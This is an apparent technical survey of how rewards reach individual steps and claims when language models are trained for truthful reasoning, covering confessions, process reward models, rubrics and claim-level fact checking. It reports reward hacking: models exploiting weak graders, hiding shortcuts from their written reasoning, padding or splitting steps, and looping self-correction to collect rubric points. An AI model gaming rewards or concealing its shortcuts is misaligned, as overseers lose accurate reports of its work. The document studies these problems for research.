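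In tests designed to provoke violations, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That percentage counts all cases, including those with no violation, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about one in 18 if it broke them in 80 percent of cases, and more than one in five if it broke them in 20 percent. The true share is probably closer to one in 18, because the tests were meant to produce many violations.

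OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, so their scores rose with the weak grader but fell with a stronger one. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted almost all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is easier than inventing a consistent story that gets past the grader. This suggests that a grader too weak to prevent exploitation in the answer may still be good enough to train accurate confessions.

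Almost all missed confessions, though, occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. A model that believes the tower opened in 1899 wouldn't know to confess that error. Confessions should work better for the invented survey or the false word counts, where the model has some way of knowing that it made them up.

A confession also doesn't change the answer, so the user still reads the wrong word count. Since the confession can't affect the answer's reward, any reward the false claim earned still reinforces it. As OpenAI writes of confessions, "They do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." A developer could use them to find out which false claims a grader rewards and then repair the grader. If confessions directly affected the answer's reward, the model would again have an incentive to deny everything.

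Separate rewards don't guarantee separate effects on the model either. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confessions train the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so training for honest reports could also change those answers, for better or worse. Its method keeps the honest reporting in a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the model writes its main answer.

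Rewards can also reach the wrong text by mistake. If a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, the model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

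## Does scoring each reasoning step stop wrong steps from being rewarded?

With a *process reward*, a person or a model judges each reasoning step separately. This can catch errors that a grader of the whole answer missed, which dividing up that grader's score can't do. Developers usually train a language model, called a *process reward model*, to judge the steps. It takes a problem and the solution so far, and outputs a score for the latest step. If a false step gets a low score even when the final answer is right, training no longer has to reward it along with the rest of the solution. Whether it gets a low score depends on the labels that the process reward model learned from.

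### True steps and useful steps

The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. Every step before the mistake counted as correct. The mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect, even if a later step was true. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

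Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by sampling continuations after each step, as VinePPO does. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) labels each step with the percentage of continuations that reach the right answer, where a human label would be 0 or 1. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model that works much like PPO's critic and marks an error where the model's prediction drops by more than a set amount.

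Labels of this second kind measure whether a step is useful, not whether it is true. Suppose one step of the Eiffel Tower answer is "The tower opened in 1899". If eight of ten continuations explain the tower's growth correctly whether the step gives this false date or the true one, both dates get 0.8. A false step also gets a high score if the model reliably corrects it. If the model usually fails to finish a difficult proof, a true first step toward it gets a low score.

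*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that using the success rate after each step as that step's reward can lead to the wrong policy. For example, suppose the model that writes the continuations succeeds 60 percent of the time after opening A and 10 percent after opening B. With the best possible second step, A succeeds 70 percent of the time and B always does. Adding the success rates after the two steps gives 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 for A and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 for B, so training favors A, the worse opening.

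Rewarding each step for the *change* in the success rate, as VinePPO does, fixes this problem. If the success rate is $s$ before the first step, the changes add up to $0.7 - s$ for A and $1 - s$ for B, so B correctly scores higher. Jia and colleagues prove that this works whichever policy writes the continuations. But as with ABC and RED, the best policy is the same as under the original reward, so a false date that doesn't affect the outcome still isn't penalized.

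### Wrong steps under outcome and process feedback

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the school math problems in GSM8K. They gave one version of the model a prompt with five worked examples as its starting point, and first trained another to imitate human solutions to the training problems.

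The reinforcement learning was simpler than PPO or GRPO. The model wrote up to 96 solutions to each problem, then learned to imitate the ones a filter kept. The first filter kept solutions with the correct final answer, which gave any wrong steps in them the same credit as the right ones. The second kept the solution that a reward model scored highest. The third sampled 96 candidates for each step and continued from the highest-scoring one.

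The researchers tested each model by sampling 96 solutions and choosing one by majority vote or with a reward model. People then checked the steps in 200 solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then final-answer filter | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Prompt, then final-answer filter | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
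| Prompt, then filter by outcome-trained reward model | Same reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then filter by step-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then filter by outcome-trained reward model | Reward model trained on outcomes | 12.7% | 3.4% |

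The first and fourth rows have similar rates of wrong answers, but flawed reasoning was much more common in the model that learned from final answers. One of its solutions correctly calculates that a man who uses six face masks a day uses 12 in two days, but one of the steps is "there are 2 days in a day".

This doesn't show that rewarding final answers made flawed reasoning more common. The prompted model had seen only five human solutions, and Uesato and colleagues didn't report how often its reasoning was flawed before reinforcement learning. For the model trained on human solutions, the rate of flawed reasoning was 11.4 percent without the final-answer filter and 12.1 percent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

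The last two rows are more surprising. A reward model trained only on final answers did as well as one trained on human step labels. Its predictions after each step even agreed more with the human step labels (85 percent) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer and comparing it with the one given. A reward model can then learn to judge steps without step labels if bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. The researchers expect this to hold less well outside mathematics, where bad behavior such as manipulating a user can improve the outcome.

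The raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent in the first row would be 7.9 percent if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7 percent if one was enough. The difference between 3.4 and 3.8 percent is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the drop from between roughly 12 and 20 percent to between 3 and 6 percent is probably real.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of labels for training reward models on MATH, a set of harder problems. To save money, the researchers used a large process reward model instead of human labelers to label individual steps and whole solutions. The third kind of label came from checking the final answer. Reward models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, from one solution per problem to 200. Those trained on the large model's whole-solution labels came second, and those trained on final-answer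 checks came last.

The gap between second and last place suggests how much lucky right answers hurt performance, since the main weakness of checking only the answer is that it approves solutions with faulty reasoning. The gap between first and second place suggests what a reward model gains from learning *where* an error is. Lightman and colleagues consider this second gap more relevant, because lucky answers are unusually common in MATH. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the overall improvement from human step labels in their work at about 8 percent. That figure measures success at finding right answers, not how many false steps remained in the chosen solutions.

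### What happens to a wrong step in a right solution

Step scores change what a model writes only if they are used in the training update, not just to choose the better of two finished solutions. Three recent methods use them in training, but differ greatly in how they treat a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model only to find the first error, and only in solutions with a wrong answer. The method is mainly meant to stop training from penalizing correct steps. Of 3,000 failed solutions, 88 percent had at least one correct step before the first error, and these steps made up 34 percent of the solution on average.

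The method asks the model to number its steps, and treats the first step with a score below 0.8 as the first error. Every token then gets a value:

$$A=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is right}\\ 0.5 & \text{if the answer is wrong and the token is in the rewarded part before the first error}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The update subtracts the average value of the group's solutions from each token's reward. If one solution in a group of four is right and each of the other three earns the 0.5 on half of its tokens, the average is 0.4375. Tokens in the right solution then get +0.56, those in the good beginnings of the failed solutions get +0.06, and those after the errors get −0.44. The method raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points over GRPO for three Qwen3 models.

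But a wrong step in a solution with the right answer still gets the full +0.56, because the method doesn't check such solutions for errors. It would not have changed the reward for any of the 350 wrong steps that Xie and colleagues found in solutions with right answers.

Xie and colleagues do score these steps. For each of 16,000 problems, GPT-5 wrote several solutions, then compared those that succeeded with those that failed and drew up a rubric, a checklist of good moves and known mistakes. During training, another language model judges which items apply to a solution and which step each item concerns. Good moves add to a step's score and mistakes subtract from it. The method then compares the scores for the same step number across the group and adds the result to the usual advantage:

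$$\hat A_i^{(t)}=\underbrace{\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}}_{\text{from the outcome}}+\underbrace{\frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}}_{\text{from the step}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for the final answer and the format, $d_{k,i}$ is the rubric score of step $k$ in solution $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that step's scores in the group.

Because the step part is relative, the penalty for a mistake depends on how common the mistake is. Suppose all eight solutions in a group have a rubric score for step 3, and the scores differ only in whether the step contains a certain mistake. For a solution with the right answer and an outcome advantage of +1, the numbers are:

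| Solutions with the mistake | Step part for the mistake | Step part for avoiding it | Total for the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −1.65 |
| 4 of 8 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.38 | +2.65 | +0.62 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | n/a | +1 |

A rare mistake loses all of its reward, while a common one keeps most of it. But a solution that avoids the common mistake is reinforced much more strongly, and the average update depends on the difference between solutions with and without the mistake, so the reward the mistake keeps matters less than it seems. The method provides no signal against a mistake only when every solution contains it.

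The rubric's coverage is a bigger problem. GPT-5 builds the rubric from differences between successful and failed solutions, so a false remark that is equally common in both, like the ignored date, is unlikely to become a rubric item.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way answered an average of 72.5 percent of problems correctly across six benchmarks. Training with the same rubrics but a single score per solution gave 69.0 percent, and training with DAPO, which rewarded only the outcome, gave 67.3 percent. Xie and colleagues also checked the reasoning on AIME 2025, where 46.7 percent of solutions had a right answer and no wrong step after training with step-wise scores, compared with 34.5 percent after training with a single rubric score.

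Those percentages represent 10 of 29 solutions and 14 of 30. Two of the 12 right answers under the single score had a wrong step, compared with none of the 14 under step-wise scoring. If two solutions with wrong steps were placed at random among these 26, both would fall in the single-score group about one time in five. None of the untrained model's four right answers had a wrong step either. The check left out DAPO, so it can't show whether step-wise rewards remove more wrong steps than outcome rewards do.

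Nie and colleagues go furthest in separating a step's reward from the outcome. Their method, for questions about a source text, treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step, and a small model checks whether the text supports it. Leaving out penalties for repetition, the reward for the tokens of a sentence is:

| | Sentence is faithful | Sentence is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | −1 |
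| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |

An unfaithful sentence always gets the lowest possible reward, so subtracting a group average can't make its training signal positive. The drawback is that faithful sentences in a failed solution also get −1, which is the problem Liu and colleagues set out to fix.

When the method finds an unfaithful sentence, it also has the model write a new continuation from the point just before that sentence. Training uses both versions. If the original version's reward is $R$ and the new version's is $R'$, the shared beginning effectively gets their average, the original continuation gets $(R-R')/2$ relative to that average, and the new one gets $(R'-R)/2$. Because both continuations start from the same text, comparing them removes much of the noise from earlier parts of the solution.

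After training, far fewer sentences in the reasoning were unfaithful. These are the shares for questions about news articles, according to a judge that was not part of the training:

| Model and final answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, right | 21.0% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, wrong | 40.6% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, right | 8.3% | 5.4% |
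| Qwen3-1.7B, wrong | 19.7% | 11.5% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that training with step rewards can reduce false statements in solutions with right answers. The drop is in a count of sentences, so shorter reasoning alone would not produce it. However, the table has no figures for GRPO, and the sentence rewards may not be the main cause of the drop. Nie and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time for the 1.5B model and tested its final answers on five question sets.

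| Version | Faithful answers | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |
| Without the penalty for repeated phrases | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| Without the penalty for redundant sentences | 77.9% | 61.1 |

Without resampling, but with every sentence still scored, the answers were hardly more faithful than before training and much less faithful than under GRPO, so scoring sentences was not enough by itself. Nie and colleagues did not test resampling without sentence scores, so we can't tell how much the scores contribute. It would also help to know how each version affected the reasoning, since a sentence reward could make the reasoning more faithful without making the answer more faithful.

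### How models exploit step rewards

A model can raise its step rewards without reasoning any better, most simply by writing more steps that score well. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from process reward models and no check of the final answer. With two existing types of reward model, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the outputs became very long and almost entirely repetitive.

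If training adds up ordinary step scores, a filler step with a score of 0.9 raises the total by 0.9. Zhang and colleagues propose a reward that doesn't have this weakness. Their reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that the solution goes wrong at step $t$ given that it was on track before, and the step's reward is

$$r_t=\log(1-h_t)$$

The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. No reward can be above zero, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its total. Five steps that each have a 10 percent risk of going wrong give a total of −0.53, which corresponds to a 59 percent chance of success.

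Training with this reward stayed stable, and accuracy on MATH-500 reached 77.8 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for a reward based on the true answers. But "going wrong" here means that the solution can no longer reach the right answer. A false remark doesn't count as an error if the solution can still reach that answer, so the reward model isn't required to penalize it.

The model trained by Liu and colleagues exploited a different loophole. Their method rewards everything before the first wrong step, and a step is whatever the model puts under a numbered heading. The model could split a large step containing an error into many small ones, so that most of the text fell in steps that still counted as correct. The number of steps rose sharply. Liu and colleagues now leave a stretch of text before the first error unrewarded, equal in length to the problem statement, and this largely stopped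 the splitting.

Scoring sentences for faithfulness gives a model an incentive to write true sentences that add nothing, such as restatements of the source text. Nie and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for a faithful sentence if it closely resembles an earlier one. The first such sentence gets 0.8 instead of 1, and the reward falls by another 0.2 with each further sentence that resembles the same earlier one, to a minimum of zero. A separate penalty covers repeated phrases. In the table above, removing that penalty hurt the results much more than removing the one for redundant sentences.

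Rubrics can reward the appearance of careful work. For example, if a rubric gives points for checking a result, a model can keep checking. Xie and colleagues counted a solution as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, started over at step 1, repeated its headings or duplicated more than a tenth of its paragraphs. They applied this test to 960 AIME 2025 solutions per model.

| Model | Solutions that loop | Self-correction phrases per solution |
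|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| Single rubric score | 48.1% | 25.4 |
| Step-wise rubric scores | 26.5% | 14.8 |

By Xie and colleagues' definition, the model looped even more often before training, although they present the 48.1 percent as a result of rewarding visible effort. The single rubric score did change the kind of looping. The untrained model repeated itself with hardly any self-correction, while the trained one corrected itself an average of 25 times per solution. Step-wise scoring reduced both the looping and the self-correction, but the model still corrected itself far more often than before training. Without figures for a model trained only on outcomes, it's hard to say how much of this self-correction, if any, comes from the rubric.

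*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that these problems are to be expected. Automatic checks of the final answer replaced learned reward models, which could be fooled, and a process reward model reintroduces a learned model to score each step. The paper instead proposes having the model write its solution as a program and checking each operation against its declared input and output types. A program can run these checks exhaustively, and persuasive wording can't affect the result. But the checks would accept 1899 as well as 1889, because both are valid years.

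### Are step rewards necessary?

DeepSeek found that step rewards worked better than outcome rewards in DeepSeekMath, but didn't use them in DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. And the model being trained will exploit a learned process reward model, so the reward model has to be retrained, which takes more resources.

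The three methods from 2026 only partly address these objections. They define steps by numbered headings or sentences, and Liu and colleagues' model exploited that definition. All three keep an automatic check of the final answer and give the step judge a smaller role to limit the damage from bad judgments. Liu and colleagues use the judge only to locate the first error, because benchmarks can measure how well it does this. They also tested the older approach of averaging the step scores into the reward for the whole solution, which did worse than plain GRPO for all three models.

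Jia and colleagues question the need for step labels on theoretical grounds. Their theorem concerns a fixed set of solutions, each with a single total score. One first looks for a function $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards in each solution add up to its score as closely as possible. Then one trains on these inferred step rewards as if they were real labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

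$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average score and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the score that the inferred rewards predict. $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal D|$ the number of solutions in the data and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions. The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy: it is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some step in some situation and how often the data contain it.

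For a given $C$, doubling the number of steps $H$ requires eight times as many solutions for the same precision. The number of solutions needed grows as a power of $H$, whereas researchers had feared it would grow exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is not fundamentally harder to learn from than step feedback, and that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

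The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- One policy produced all the data beforehand. Jia and colleagues leave training that collects new data as it goes, like GRPO, to future work.
- The score of a solution is the sum of true step rewards, and the true reward function is among the candidates.
- What happens next depends only on the current situation, and different solutions can pass through the same situation.
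- The data cover what the policy does, so that $C$ is not too large.

The last two are a problem for language models. When a model writes text, the current situation is everything it has written so far, so two different solutions never reach the same situation again after they diverge. $C$ then compares the probabilities of entire solutions. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, the ratio for the whole solution is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to DPO, and say the bound is most useful in settings such as robotics.

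Liu and colleagues prove that rewarding steps can take far fewer samples than rewarding outcomes. They model reasoning as a tree with $H$ levels in which very few paths lead to the right answer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning from outcomes takes at least about $2^H/H$ samples, whereas rewarding the correct steps before the first error takes at most about $H$. With 20 levels, that is roughly 52,000 samples versus 20. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because when right paths are rare, coverage is poor and $C$ is enormous. Together, the two theorems suggest that step rewards help most when a model almost never solves a problem, and much less when its samples already include many good solutions.

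Both theorems are about how much data it takes to reach a high score, so neither rules out false steps that leave the score unchanged. In Jia and colleagues' setup, the true step rewards have to add up to the outcome. If the grader ignores the date, a correct set of step rewards can give zero to both 1899 and 1889, and a policy that always writes 1899 can be optimal. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that each inferred step reward is right. If one is 0.3 too high and the next is 0.3 too low, the total is still right.

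If a developer gives −1 to every false step, whether or not it affects the answer, the total reward no longer depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It contains information that no number of final answers could supply, and the theorem doesn't show that this information is unnecessary. In school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues' reward model could learn most of it from final answers because a wrong step usually ruins the result. But if an explanation of why iron expands opens with a wrong year, the error doesn't affect the explanation, so a reward model would have to learn about it from someone who had looked up the date.

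## Does checking each factual claim stop false ones from being reinforced?

Several methods look up the date during training. Most of them work in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each of which can be true or false on its own.
2. A checker, usually also a language model, compares each claim with a source, such as an encyclopedia, web pages or documents supplied with the question.
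3. Software finds the tokens that express each claim.
4. A rule turns the verdicts into rewards or advantages for those tokens.

With a check like this, training can make "1899" less likely even when the rest of the answer is excellent. Wu and colleagues took an early step in this direction in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). People marked the faulty parts of long answers, and separate reward models learned to score relevance, factual errors and completeness. The factual-error model gave a reward after every sentence instead of once at the end.

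Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, replaced the annotators with the model being trained. In their method, RLFH, the model splits its own answer into statements and compares each one with Wikipedia passages. It labels the statement as correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong, and rates how informative it is from 1 to 5. The reward for truth is

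$$r_{\text{truth}}=\alpha\, f(\text{truth label})\,\big|g(\text{information rating})\big|$$

where $f$ and $g$ turn the labels into numbers and $\alpha$ is a constant. The sign comes from $f$, so an important falsehood costs more than a trivial one. A second reward grows with the amount of information in each sentence, to stop the model from avoiding penalties by saying very little. PPO receives the truth reward at the last token of the statement. As with RED, a false date can still pick up credit from a true statement that follows it.

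RLFH tests whether the placement of rewards matters by training the same models in two ways, either with a reward for each statement or with the same kind of verdicts added up into one value for the whole response. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of correct statements rose from 63.9 to 64.7 percent with one value per response and to 68.6 percent with a reward for each statement. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the single value reduced the number of correct facts per answer from 4.6 to 3.6, while statement rewards raised it to 6.2. Both methods reduced the number of wrong facts.

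Qwen2.5-7B responded differently. Rewarding each statement separately cut the wrong facts in its biographies from 23.1 to 15.5, but the correct ones also fell, from 20.9 to 17.5. It answered 59 percent of the biography requests, down from 73 percent, compared with 65 percent when one reward covered the whole answer. So finer rewards made this model more cautious, and the share of correct statements doesn't reflect what it left out.

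### Two rules for the Eiffel Tower answer

Li and Ng proposed a method called FSPO, which changes the sign of the advantage where a sentence's verdict disagrees with the answer's score. A small model checks whether the source supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. If the whole answer has advantage $A$, the tokens of the sentence get

$$\hat A=\begin{cases}|A| & \text{if the source supports the sentence}\\ -|A| & \text{if the source contradicts it}\\ A & \text{if it does neither}\end{cases}$$

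The method calculates $A$ by adding the average of the sentence verdicts (each +1, −1 or 0) to the reward for a correct answer, then comparing the totals within the group as GRPO does.

In the earlier group of four answers, one explains the tower's growth correctly but gives the year as 1899. If the other three give a wrong explanation and the right year, every answer has one true and one false sentence, so the verdicts average zero and leave the rewards unchanged. FSPO then turns the +1.73 for "1899" into −1.73 and the −0.58 for each "1889" into +0.58, so training discourages the wrong year and reinforces the right one.

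The rule still has no effect when all the answers in a group earn the same total reward, because $A$ is then zero and changing its sign does nothing. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that sentence verdicts always provide a signal, as Li and Ng suggest they do.

(Nie and colleagues' method for rewarding faithful sentences is called FaithRL. Gui and colleagues published a different method under the same name in February 2026.)

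**BALTO** doesn't use the answer's advantage at all. Li and colleagues have the checker find the smallest part of a false claim that makes it false, such as a name or a figure. If a response has $N^-$ such tokens and $N^+$ tokens in true claims, the advantages are

$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{for a false token}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a true claim}\\ 0 & \text{for any other token}\end{cases}$$

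The positive and negative advantages add up to zero. With 3 false tokens and 60 true ones, for example, each true token gets +0.05. Every token in a response without errors gets zero, so the model gains nothing by adding more safe facts to it. If a response has false tokens but no true ones, only the penalty applies.

Suppose that in the answer "Iron expands with heat, so the tower grows in summer. It opened in 1899", the explanation has 15 tokens and the year has two.

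| Part of the answer | Equal credit | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | +1.73 | +1.73 | +0.13 |
| "It opened in" | +1.73 | −1.73 | 0 |
| "1899" | +1.73 | −1.73 | −1 |

Under both rules, training pushes the date in a consistent direction, which doesn't happen when the date is ignored. Suppose the year is a single token, and the model writes 1899 in 30 percent of cases and 1889 in the rest. Under BALTO, 1899 gets −1, while 1889 gets 0 if the answer has no other errors. The average advantage is −0.3, so the raw score of 1899 changes on average by $\eta\times0.3\times(-1+0.3)$, or $-0.21\eta$, per sample. The score of 1889 rises by the same amount, even though its own advantage is zero, because their probabilities must sum to 1.

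BALTO's training has no separate reward for a helpful explanation. A developer who added one with equal credit would bring back part of the original problem. In the answer above, "1899" would get 1.73 − 1 = +0.73, so this one update would make the wrong date more likely. On average, however, the reward for the explanation cancels out for the date, as before, leaving BALTO's push of $-0.21\eta$.

The balance also has the odd effect of rewarding a true claim more in an answer full of errors than in a nearly perfect one. With ten false tokens and five true ones, each true token gets an advantage of +2. Li and colleagues describe the advantages as staying between −1 and 1, but that holds only if true tokens are at least as common as false ones.

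### How much does placement add?

The BALTO experiments compared several rules using the same checker, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth and the financial questions of FinLLM-Eval. "Faithful" is the share of responses with no unfaithful claims. "As many claims" is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response.

| Training | RAGTruth: faithful | As many claims | FinLLM-Eval: faithful | As many claims |
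|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | n/a | 34.6% | n/a |
| GRPO, 1 only if every claim is faithful | 89.8% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| GRPO, share of faithful claims | 92.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| FSPO | 73.1% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| BALTO | 98.4% | 71.1% | 92.5% | 57.9% |

On the financial questions, BALTO raised faithfulness by 57.9 points, and a single score for the share of faithful claims raised it by 57.1. On RAGTruth, the gains were 58.0 and 51.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking the claims. Assigning the verdicts to tokens added 0.8 points on the financial questions and 6.4 on RAGTruth, and BALTO also improved faster early in training.

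The second measure counts claims whether or not they are true. If a model drops a false claim and adds nothing in its place, it does worse on this measure, so the fall overstates the loss of true content. Li and colleagues treat the untrained model as perfect on this measure and multiply the two measures to get an overall score. BALTO raised Qwen3-8B's overall score on both sets but lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's, from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval.

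BALTO also improved accuracy on ConFiQA, which is scored without the checker. Its questions are about passages with deliberately altered facts, and a simple text match shows whether the model followed the passage. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 70.6 to 80.2 percent with BALTO, compared with 74.4 percent when the reward was the share of faithful claims and 66.4 percent with FSPO.

FSPO's faithfulness is probably low here because the model earns credit for making more claims, even if a few are wrong. In an answer with 60 true and 3 false tokens, FSPO's advantages add up to $57|A|$, which is positive whether the answer did well or badly. Other tests of BALTO's balance fit this explanation. When every true token got a fixed +1, 77.4 percent of the financial responses had as many claims as before, but only 49.6 percent were faithful. When true tokens got nothing, 36.1 percent had as many claims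 as before and 78.2 percent were faithful, both lower than with BALTO.

Li and Ng had found that FSPO did better than ordinary GRPO with the same verdicts averaged into the reward, but their tests were different. They trained on mathematics as well as factual questions, and measured accuracy on mathematics problems and on choosing the true answer from two. Neither test would show whether a model made too many claims.

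### The variance theorem

Li and colleagues also prove that BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's under certain conditions. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in a response and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single token's gradient. Then

$$V_{\text{GRPO}}\ge T\sigma^2,\qquad V_{\text{BALTO}}\le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]\,\sigma^2$$

so BALTO has the lower variance if $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]<T$. The theorem assumes that all tokens' gradients have the same covariance matrix, that any two are related by a single correlation coefficient, and that these coefficients are not negative on average. It treats the length as fixed, and leaves out clipping and the division by length.

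A response with three false tokens meets the condition if it has more than 36 tokens, but the required length grows with the square of the number of false tokens. If 2.77 percent of tokens are false, the average in the financial responses, the condition fails for responses longer than about 325 tokens. BALTO's variance could still be lower beyond that point, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem also covers only the variation among responses with the same reward and the same pattern of true and false tokens. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore doesn't show which method has the lower total variance.

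Lower variance alone doesn't make a method better. Dividing all of GRPO's advantages by ten would cut the variance by a factor of 100 without making the updates any more informative. BALTO's gradients were much smaller, averaging 0.020 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the methods that score whole responses. It would be more useful to compare the noise with the size of the signal, but the theorem doesn't do this.

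According to a second theorem, GRPO's penalty for a rare bad response grows without limit as the share of good responses approaches 100 percent near the end of training. In practice, the group size limits the penalty, which can't exceed 2.65 in a group of eight responses.

### Is one better score enough?

A penalty on the whole answer can remove a false claim even though it also applies to the true claims. Suppose the grader gives 1 only if every claim is right, and everything apart from the date is right with probability $c$. Answers with 1899 always score 0, and answers with 1889 score $c$ on average. With the same 30 percent as before, the raw score of 1899 changes by $-0.21c\,\eta$ per sample. The penalties on the true claims largely cancel, as before.

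The weakness is that the factor $c$ shrinks as an answer makes more claims. If each of the other claims is right 90 percent of the time, $c$ is 0.35 with ten of them and 0.005 with fifty. At 0.005, nearly every group has only zero rewards, which give GRPO no training signal. BALTO's push on the date does not shrink as the number of claims grows.

An all-or-nothing score also discourages detail. Adding a claim that is right with probability $p$ lowers the chance of a reward from $c$ to $pc$. The model is therefore more likely to be rewarded if it leaves out even a claim that it gets right 99 percent of the time. This fits the table above, where the all-or-nothing score preserved fewer claims than the score based on the share of claims that were faithful.

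Results from a reward called Binary RAR suggest that the loss is avoidable. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction with retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The checker read the whole response at once instead of splitting it into claims. In long answers by Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR reduced the share of incorrect claims from 76.2 to 45.8 percent, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. A reward based on the share of verified claims reduced the share of incorrect claims to 51.7 percent. A score for general response quality fell by 1.4 percent with Binary RAR and by 22.8 percent with the other reward.

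Several choices probably helped the model keep true content. The reward penalized only contradictions, so the model wasn't penalized for a true claim that the pages didn't mention. A separate penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged it from dropping detail. The researchers also stopped training if a version's score fell by more than 10 percent on any test of general ability. Chen and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no reward is harder to exploit because a change of style earns no partial credit.

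**Meta's reward** combines three scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

where $T$ is now the number of claims, $F$ the number that web searches support, and the last term is $\mu$ if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. Every token of an answer still gets the same advantage.

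They gave Llama-3.1-8B some example answers to imitate, then trained it with different weights. These are averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | n/a |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
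| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

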